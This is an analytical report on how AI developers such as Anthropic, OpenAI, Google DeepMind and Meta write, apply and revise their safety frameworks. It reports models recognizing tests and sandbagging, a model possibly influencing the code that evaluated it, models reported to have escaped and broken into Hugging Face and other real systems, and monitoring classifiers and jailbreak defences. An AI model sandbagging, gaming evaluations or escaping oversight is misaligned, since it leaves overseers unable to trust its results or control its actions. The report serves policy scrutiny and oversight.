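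METR nevertheless agreed that the model was not close to automating research and that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating an important scientific field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, which makes the criticism more credible than the agreement. The public use came after the release, so it could not have supported the decision to release the model.

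In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought releasing the model was right but wrote that the process behind the release "is breaking down". The piece also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who didn't expect the model to be dangerous but thought a survey of the company's own employees could be affected by groupthink and social pressure.

The survey's weakness had little practical effect in this case. The lower level required a written case about misaligned models and a security standard that Anthropic already met. The company described its position as a "gray zone" and published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

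Anthropic has since reached the same conclusion about stronger models. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 was well below the level of its human engineers and in line with the expected trend, and said METR's tests were consistent with this.

### The incentive not to declare a crossing

Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have had far more serious consequences for Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy would have required the company to pause or slow down if a model reached the upper AI research level or the threshold for helping state weapons programs. Giving his own views, he said he believed this would badly damage the company and do the public little good.

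He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. He had felt this pressure himself, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the company's justifications for its new policy, which dropped the commitment to pause.

Karnofsky was in a good position to know, and the admission is awkward for his employer. But he was also arguing for the rewrite, and a harmful incentive in the old policy helped his case. His account is strong evidence that the pressure existed, but it doesn't show that the pressure changed a result.

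Such pressure can bias results without anyone falsifying them if evaluators examine alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones. They will find real mistakes in the alarming results, because most tests contain some, but miss similar mistakes in the reassuring ones. The follow-up to the staff survey fit this pattern, although the lower research level imposed little burden and Anthropic had good reason to question those answers.

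If crossing a threshold has serious consequences, the company has a strong incentive to prepare for that moment, but also to avoid finding that the threshold has been crossed. Karnofsky argues that people will find it easier to be honest in Anthropic's new Risk Reports because an unwelcome conclusion no longer brings such severe consequences. He is probably right, but an honest assessment that a model is dangerous is less useful if the company has promised to do less in response.

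### Short tests and models that recognize them

Evaluators also have to finish before a launch. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week each to test Opus 4.6's biological and hacking abilities. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, praised Anthropic for disclosing this but said outside testers had no time for meaningful tests.

A short test can show that a model is capable of something, as when a week of hacking tests uncovered several previously unknown flaws in real software. It is much less useful for showing that a model is incapable, since the testers may have run out of time before finding the right approach.

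Time limits also affect trials with human participants. In the virus protocol trial, people using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6 critical failures, while those using the newer Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain part of the gap, so the newer model may have looked less helpful because its users had less time.

Rushing can also affect the testing software. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to fix problems in the systems that were evaluating it. A misaligned model could use such access to influence its own results. The company found no sign of this and thought the risk was small, but warned that its teams might come to accept code changes they didn't fully understand. These examples show that testing is rushed, but not whether developers spend less time on it than before. Anthropic tried to address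 the problem in 2024 by extending the maximum interval between its evaluations from three months to six. This gave its teams more time for each round but also let models change more between rounds.

More time would not solve the problem of models that recognize tests. A model that detects it is being tested might behave better than usual. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Either way, the results would make the model look safer than it is.

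Anthropic's researchers looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6. They also suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, then repeated some behavioural tests and a test of biological knowledge. If a model does better on a knowledge test when it no longer suspects it is being tested, it may have been holding back. But this method depends on finding the right internal representations, so it can't fully settle the question. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report still listed as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

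If models get better at recognizing tests, a commitment based on test scores will protect less over time. Even if the developer keeps the same test and cut-off, the scores will be weaker evidence.

### When judgement is better than a benchmark

The best argument for relying on judgement is that mechanically following benchmark scores can be worse. Anthropic's staff noticed problems with Opus 4.6 that its benchmarks had missed. With some help, the model could sometimes finish a week-long task in less than a day. But it struggled to change its plans when it learned something new, lost track of large codebases and could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself. A company that followed only the scores might have declared that the model could replace a researcher, and METR's later assessment suggests that this would have been wrong.

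Developers can also require safeguards whenever they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. OpenAI later used similar reasoning when it restricted work on Astra.

With this approach, Anthropic may have spent a lot of effort on a danger that did not yet exist. More than nine months after the company added its protections, Karnofsky wrote that it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomized trial. That effort seems reasonable for a risk this severe.

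The approach is only as strict as the evidence a developer accepts for ruling something out. When Anthropic could no longer use the benchmarks to rule out the lower research level for Opus 4.6, it turned to a survey. Its conclusion was probably correct, but a developer that can switch to a new kind of evidence whenever the old kind becomes unfavourable could rule out almost anything.

Judgement would be harder to skew if developers decided before testing whom to ask, what to ask and which answers would count as crossing the threshold. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer that meant a chance below 1 percent. Anthropic already sets criteria in advance for some tests that depend on human judgement. Before a trial with 20 biologists, it specified that it would need to see a significant advantage for those using Claude and complete success by at least some of them. The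 Claude users scored about twice as high as the others, but the expert graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was likely to work.

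## Turning promised safeguards into working controls

Once a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, or can't rule out that it has, engineers have to build the safeguards promised in the developer's framework. The promise usually describes an outcome. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic's policy required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Engineers work toward that outcome by installing access controls, logs and alarms, and someone then has to judge whether these together achieve it.

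### From an outcome to a checklist

That requirement was part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divided ASL-3 into a security standard against theft and a deployment standard against misuse, with criteria for each. One security criterion was sufficient investment, which the company expected to mean "roughly 5-10% of employees" working on security.

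Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when the company first applied the standard, lists the measures taken to meet each criterion. For investment, Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles", which is within the expected range, and concluded that it had fulfilled this commitment. But a headcount doesn't measure whether a thief could get the weights, and the company decides which jobs count as security-adjacent. A completed list can replace the outcome it was meant to secure, because people stop asking whether the measures work as a whole.

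Other items were much more directly tied to preventing theft of the model weights. Anthropic added more than 100 controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a low enough limit would give security staff time to notice a theft in progress. Employees who want access to the weights need a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Anthropic described the limit on outgoing data as preliminary, and the company still had to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. A list of controls doesn't show how many exceptions each one has, so practice can easily begin to drift from the commitment through those exceptions.

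The deployment standard became narrower as engineers worked out what it meant. It required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". After consulting biosecurity experts, the company reasoned that making a biological weapon would take many exchanges with the model, so an attacker would need a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets around a model's protections. Anthropic built classifiers to scan users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. At first these covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

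Each of these decisions is defensible, especially if biological weapons are the worst danger. But someone who read only the standard would not have guessed that the classifiers covered only one of the four kinds of weapon. The policy also set no pass mark for how well the safeguards had to withstand testers' attacks. Anthropic explained in a footnote that the right mark would depend on other things, such as how quickly it could respond to jailbreaks.

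In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the detailed technical requirements for ASL-3 with overall standards so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. It also published a "non-binding" list of planned controls, including approving all software on staff computers and planting fake model weights as bait for intruders. Engineers gained room to improve on the plan, but the specific controls became optional, and the company was left to judge whether it met the binding standards. Some critics thought the new standards were too vague to count as a real commitment.

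Even so, the promise led to working safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic credited the deployment standard with pushing it to develop more accurate classifiers. This is the company's own assessment, but outsiders had also tested the classifiers. Testers, including researchers Anthropic paid to attack them, found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had identified fixes.

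### Which insiders the security standard covers

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote about theft by its own staff. The new version excluded far more people than the March version, in which Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most insider risk".

| | March 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
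| Insiders excluded | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Definition of a sophisticated insider | None | Someone with persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access |

In ordinary English, a sophisticated insider is a skilled one, but the new definition depends on access instead. It includes a careless new employee with the right permissions and leaves out a skilled hacker in the sales department who lacks them. The March text did not exclude an engineer who wanted to sell the weights. The May text excludes that engineer if their job gives them access to the relevant systems, so the standard no longer covers the people best placed to steal the weights.

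Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its update page. How minor it was depends on how many people have such access and what counts as a system that processes weights, but the policy doesn't specify either. Critics' guesses at the number of people with access ranged from fewer than a hundred to a few thousand.

Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that required the standard. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights would therefore add little risk. For AI that automates research, it worried mainly about models sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

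The argument about weapons has some force, because a jailbreak posted online could reach thousands of people within a day. But a thief could post the weights online too, and anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model without classifiers. In its activation report, Anthropic justified protecting the weights on the grounds that stealing them would give attackers "persistent and unfettered access".

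The argument about AI research implies that theft hardly matters at that threshold, which makes it hard to see why the policy required a standard against theft there. Critics pointed out that a rival or a hostile government could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. They added that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. The standard still had to stop organized crime groups, and a company that can't stop privileged employees from stealing a model may also struggle to stop someone using their passwords.

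The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic's controls met the new wording but not the old. If so, and if the company had already concluded that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, it might have been out of compliance before the edit. The public evidence doesn't settle this, because the policy allowed temporary measures that gave equivalent protection and the activation report gives no date for the decision. Requiring a second person's approval protects against some of the insiders the footnote excluded, so Anthropic's practice may have been stricter than its written policy.

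Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, because it had not determined that Opus 4 was far enough below the weapons threshold. It was still evaluating whether the model needed the safeguards and said it might later remove them. Any gap in security was therefore probably less harmful than it would have been with a model known to be dangerous. But Anthropic had just lowered the standard's requirements, and the value of the precaution depends on what those requirements are when the standard takes effect.

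Anthropic weakened the commitment openly. It published the new text, a marked-up comparison and its reasons before the release, which allowed critics to object. It also promised to strengthen its insider protections as it prepared for higher security levels, but in 2026 it moved the higher levels into its recommendations for the whole industry.

### Meta's child-safety rules as labelled examples

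A developer also has to turn promises about a model's conduct into instructions for the people who train it. Meta's were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour. Jeff Horwitz revealed the document in August 2025 in a story collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta confirmed that it was authentic.

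Meta's standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to describe a child as attractive, but prohibited them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards, according to the document.

The rest of the document also sorted examples into acceptable and unacceptable, and Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* describes more of them. If a user asked for a picture of children fighting, the chatbot could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not one girl impaling another. Hate speech was prohibited, except that the chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people.

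Examples like these help keep thousands of separate judgements consistent, which a general instruction to keep children safe would not do. But they also draw attention to the worst answer that is still acceptable. The document acknowledged that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the examples about children erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibit sexualizing children. He admitted that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* reports that Meta described the examples as notes and annotations, not the policy itself. That distinction means little to a contractor who has to accept or reject an answer and follows the examples to do it. If the official policy was as strict as Stone said, the examples were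 decoupled from it. The reporting doesn't show how often anyone used these passages in training, so their effect on the chatbots is unknown.

The approvals are hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that the passages were a mistake. One possible explanation is Meyer and Rowan's "logic of confidence": each department may have checked the parts it knew about and trusted the others to have read the rest. If so, the long list of approvals made the document seem safer than it was.

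Another story republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, about fraudulent advertising, shows how a list of rules can fail to serve its purpose. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23 percent violated its policies, while the other 77 percent violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The police did not choose the examples at random, so the percentages don't apply to all scams, but they show that staff could follow the rules correctly and still leave most of these ads alone.

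Meta removed the passages about children after Horwitz asked about them. It left other passages he had flagged unchanged and declined to share the new version. Two weeks later, Meta began training its systems to avoid flirting with minors or discussing suicide and self-harm with them, according to Reuters' *Meta to add new AI safeguards after teen safety concerns* (2025). The company also temporarily limited which AI characters (chatbots with invented personalities) minors could use. The Decoder (2025) reported that another Meta spokesperson admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate.

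Meta later relied more on controlling access. In October 2025 it announced that parents would be able to block particular characters or turn off private chats with all of them, but not with its main assistant (Fortune, 2025). Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, reported that the company was suspending teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it developed a version for them. According to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*, the pause also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. In October 2026, Meta extended parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app, using tools described in MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

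Outsiders can check a block on access more easily than a change in training, because they can open a teenager's account and see whether a character replies. They would find it much harder to check how the main assistant, which teenagers could still use during the pause, handles a sensitive conversation.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Promises of resources look easier to verify because they can specify an amount, a period and a team. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

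Many people took OpenAI's promise to mean a fifth of all its computing power, but "to date" limited it to a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the promise covered 20, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. If the company was using 1,000 units a year by the fourth year, the team's 5 would be half a percent of the total. OpenAI could also have kept most of the 20 units for the final year without contradicting its wording. It had not disclosed how much computing power it had secured, so outsiders couldn't calculate how much it had promised.

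In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent of computing power, citing people familiar with the team. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it.

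Leike's statement makes the anonymous accounts more credible. A breach is still difficult to prove, because the four years run until July 2027 and OpenAI could count other teams' alignment research toward the commitment. But disbanding the team removed the people with the strongest reason to demand the rest of the promised compute.

The same percentage appeared in August 2026 as the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring, which the company introduced around the time of the Astra pause. It uses classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). Constantin reported that the system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Such an alert would have been useful in July, when the models that broke into Hugging Face reportedly operated for days. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the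 escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

The 2023 figure was a research budget, while the 2026 figure is the extra computing needed for a particular control. If a training run needs 100 units of computing, monitoring adds about 20, or a sixth of the new total. That amount grows with the run, so the safeguard doesn't shrink relative to the company as the 2023 promise would have. Engineers can also check whether the classifiers are running. But the amount of computing used is no evidence that the monitoring works. To show that it does, OpenAI would need to report how many dangerous actions the classifiers catch and how quickly someone responds to an alert.

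A budget can also limit a safeguard. In early 2025, Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, according to an internal document that Horwitz reviewed. Stone said this was not a hard limit. If the document was right, an undisclosed revenue limit partly determined how much fraud the team could stop.

### What makes a safeguard clause hard to weaken

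When a security commitment names the attackers it covers, outsiders can see when it is weakened. Anthropic's policy listed the attackers its security had to stop, so the company had to edit the text to exclude more of its own staff from that group, and critics noticed within days. If the policy had promised only "strong security", the company could have made the same decision internally without editing the text.

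A measurable result is most useful when it measures protection instead of effort. Security staff and computing power are easy to count, but a staged theft directly tests whether someone can take the weights. It also matters who does the measuring. Regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams, and internal documents show that Meta's staff repeated those searches and deleted what they found. This removed some real scams but also made the library a poor guide to how many remained elsewhere. A company would find it harder to prepare for tests that outsiders choose and don't announce.

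The person responsible for a safeguard needs authority over whatever it depends on. The leaders of the Superalignment team were publicly responsible for its work but did not control the computing power it needed. At Meta, several departments approved the chatbot standards, so no one person was clearly responsible for the passages about children.

A date limits how long a company can put off a promise, and it can also settle which version of the text applies. A framework could require a model to meet the safeguards in force when its final testing begins. Under that rule, Anthropic could have changed its footnote in May 2025 for later models but not for one already in testing. The rule would sometimes keep a badly drafted requirement in force for a few months, but the company could then report whether the model meets both the old and new versions.

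A clause with all four features might read: "Before any release after 1 March, an outside team with a research engineer's permissions will make ten attempts to copy the model's weights. If any attempt succeeds, the head of security will block the release." This wording would be much harder to reinterpret than "highly protected".

Passing that test would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If each attempt had a 26 percent chance of success, all ten would fail about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten failures are therefore weak evidence against a risk as high as one in four, and real thieves may try methods the testers didn't. The clause should keep the general promise alongside the test, so that a company that passes but knows of another way in still has to close it.

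## Rewriting a commitment after experience with it

A developer that finds a promise unworkable can change the text instead of reinterpreting it. METR lists plans for periodic updates among the common elements of safety frameworks, so a company that revises its framework is usually doing something it said it would do. But a company can use the same procedure to correct a mistake or to get out of a promise that has become burdensome.

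Anthropic has left the fullest record. It published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, with a changelog and, for several updates, a marked-up comparison with the previous text.

### From fixed numbers to judgement

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause development and release if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. The company also committed to test at least every three months, use 1 percent of computing power for elicitation, and design its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from becoming dangerous.

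A year later, Anthropic published a list of cases where it had fallen short of these rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring a change to its text first. In one area it had not designed its tests around the sixfold margin, because nobody could predict a model's abilities that precisely. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk.

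Version 2.0, which came out at the same time, resolved most of these problems by relaxing the rule. Anthropic doubled the interval to six months and replaced the fixed numbers with general requirements. It also stopped specifying tests in advance and had its staff make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. These changes are easy to defend, since a margin doesn't protect anyone if it can't be measured. But the fixed numbers had also made lapses visible. A test that is three days late clearly breaks a three-month rule, while people can keep arguing about whether a case is good enough.

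Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy in the same update. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own had originally triggered stronger safeguards, but now triggered only more testing. Anthropic also withdrew a promise to protect its existing models against distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. It tightened the policy elsewhere by adding a threshold for AI research and requiring written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards.

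Anthropic gave less notice when it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. The changelog for March 2025 records a decision "not to maintain" this commitment, less than two months before the company first activated ASL-3. Instead, Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds at each upgrade, which is a weaker duty than writing new tests. Its public update page mentioned the new promise but not the old one. Anthropic then changed the insider footnote in May.

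### How the exception for competitors grew

Each version of the policy has addressed what Anthropic would do if other developers were less careful. Williams and Freund trace the wording of the early exceptions, and version 3.0 has a separate appendix on the subject.

| Version | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions |
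| 2.0 (2024) | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, and would press the US government to act |
| 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic will delay its work as needed to meet a strict standard |

Between 2023 and 2024, the exception widened from an emergency measure to one that ordinary competition could trigger. In 2026, Anthropic reversed the default by making competitors' behaviour, previously a reason to relax the strict standard, a condition for applying it.

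The reversal matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what safeguards its competitors have. Suppose Anthropic has a model that could automate its own research, and two rivals are close behind. One has shown that its safeguards work, and the other has disclosed nothing. Under version 2.0, the strict standard applied unless Anthropic had grounds to think that the second rival lacked equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, the strict standard applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that both rivals have contained the risk, so it would not apply here because one has disclosed nothing. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

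Anthropic did add one duty here. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a unilateral commitment, so the change affected what it would do about more capable models. The policy now describes Anthropic's own plans for those models alongside what it thinks every developer should do.

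| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping expert teams make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses, and advice to governments on spotting such threats | A strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model |
| Automating AI research | Security research, logs of all critical development work, tests for misalignment and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that neither states nor a company's own staff, including its chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

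Both recommendations would probably require security at about "SL4" on a five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could protect a model's weights from most state-backed thieves. Anthropic implied in its old policy that it would reach something like this standard or stop. It now recommends the standard without promising to meet it. According to Anthropic, RAND considers the highest level, SL5, "currently not possible" and thinks a company would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

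Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyberattacks from the policy, without explaining why. It had been assessing cyberattacks without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer have thought these risks likely to become catastrophic. Dropping cyberattacks soon looked premature. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations.

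Anthropic's additions were mostly disclosure requirements. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are worse, and must report where its safeguards have departed from the previous report's description. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which the public would otherwise hear little about. If Anthropic starts using a new model for large-scale autonomous research, it must publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days of determining that the model is covered.

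External review is compulsory only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that has crossed the AI research threshold. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost unredacted report and can publish their criticisms. These are good terms, but Anthropic's own executives, board or trust decide whether the redactions are significant. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said that the trigger should ideally come earlier and that it was set where it is partly because of a lack of time.

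The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on. The company calls them "not hard commitments", but says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it failed to reach it. By 2 April, 37 days after publishing version 3.0, Anthropic had met two of the goals by starting a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones. Starting a project is fairly easy, so meeting that goal early is little evidence of whether the roadmap will motivate staff as strongly as a requirement that could block a launch.

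Later versions have made smaller changes. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified the AI research threshold and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It is still unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unilateral commitments, an ambiguity Williams and Freund had already pointed out.

Version 3.2 clearly strengthened the commitment by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review and approve the reviewers, whom the company had previously chosen after consulting the trust. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from that description whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach, so they have to compare the two texts.

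### Whether a promise to pause was worth keeping

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. His case for dropping the pause commitment has several steps:

1. The danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one developer pauses alone, others will carry on, and some will treat the pause as an opportunity. The total risk may not fall.
3. The old policy would probably have required a pause anyway. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the upper thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect them from state-backed attackers by then without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.
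4. Such a costly rule distorts people's judgement of whether it applies yet.
5. Anthropic should therefore promise things that are difficult but achievable, and openly report the risks that remain.

He adds that these policies were never mainly intended to produce a voluntary pause, and that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change a lot. But he wishes the original had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

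The argument depends mostly on its second step. Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate, a company that paused and raised the alarm would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. Williams and Freund see more value in a pause because, as a credible signal, it could have prompted governments or other companies to act. Neither side has much evidence, since no leading developer had tried such a pause when they wrote.

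Karnofsky had doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly because of this kind of policy. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 is a little evidence against that view, since the company stopped some training for two weeks and restricted work on Astra, partly because of its framework. But two weeks is much shorter than the years he thought Anthropic might need.

Anthropic could have avoided the third step by defining the safeguards for its upper thresholds, which it had never fully specified, in a way that made compliance easy. It says it considered this and rejected it because it "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Few outsiders would have noticed a lenient definition, whereas removing the pause commitment drew immediate criticism. Choosing the more visible change is evidence of the company's honesty, whatever one thinks of the new policy.

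Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in the AI safety community, objects to how Anthropic presented the old policy. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The subject came up because he thought Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance the state of the art. Employees disputed that promise, he says, and told him to hold the company to the policy instead. If the policy had depended on what competitors did, Anthropic could have said so plainly.

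Habryka argues more broadly that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. On this view, whether Anthropic would pause really depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, a condition the policy didn't mention. Other critics said people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this. He also denied that Anthropic could change the policy at will, since he had begun pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and it took a year.

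Habryka's argument goes too far if it means that any promise with an amendment procedure is worthless. The old policy did push Anthropic to build its classifiers, and having to justify changes in public can make a company hesitate. But his argument is strong when applied to the commitment to pause, which was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold when the company's leaders would rather continue. The year of work that Karnofsky describes also didn't protect people relying on the promise, because they didn't know the work was happening. Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy during that year, while the person who would lead the rewrite was already arguing to replace it.

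The old exception for competitors supports both Anthropic's defenders and its critics. It shows that the promise was never unconditional, as the defenders say. But it also specified when Anthropic could lower its safeguards, and the company didn't claim that those conditions had been met. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". It removed the promise because it expected to need an exception later.

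Williams and Freund, at the research organisation GovAI, at first viewed the rewrite negatively. They worried most that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and partly because they valued the new reports and roadmap. They also preferred an open change to the two alternatives they considered. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding.

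Their verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and whether other companies use it as an excuse to lower their own standards. They also think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models. This is a reasonable judgement of what Anthropic should have done in 2026, but it compares the new text with what they expected the company to do, not with what it had promised. Version 3.0 weakens that promise, even if it is also a more honest description of Anthropic's intentions.

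### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, promising a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The new text also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer.

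OpenAI's version is tighter than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which applied as soon as a competitor was about to cross a threshold. It also keeps the strict standard as the default, unlike Anthropic's 2026 policy. Its weakness is that the minimum depends on the competitor's safeguards. If the competitor has almost none, OpenAI could do very little and still be more protective, limited only by its own assessment of overall risk.

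The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for a tracked category, one of which is that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. The same document introduced those criteria. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the change, found this reasoning unconvincing. The original framework had set a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and it's hard to see why such harm would be easy to remedy. A year later, "harmful manipulation" reappeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

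OpenAI also split up its old category for autonomous models. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked risk but moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics, for which it named only "potential" responses. Ten months later, long-range autonomy was the central issue in its dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI still had no robust test for it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, called the new version "clearly better", especially because it addressed the risk of misaligned models being used inside the company. The old version had just one sentence on alignment. But the review also said the new document wasn't much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards didn't specify how much assurance OpenAI needed. In February 2026, OpenAI narrowed the internal-use clause that the review had praised.

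Google DeepMind has also both strengthened and weakened its safety framework. In February 2025, it added recommended security levels for its capability thresholds and a section on deceptive models. It also described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later and attracted far more criticism, probably because it had previously promised more. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended some of its safety reviews to large-scale internal use.

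OpenAI's next revision is still unfinished. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework and covers training as well as release. On 1 September, it was still using the existing framework to rate Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, explains how the company protects models during research, internal use and public release. The document does not revise the framework, and no new version appears to have followed by early December.

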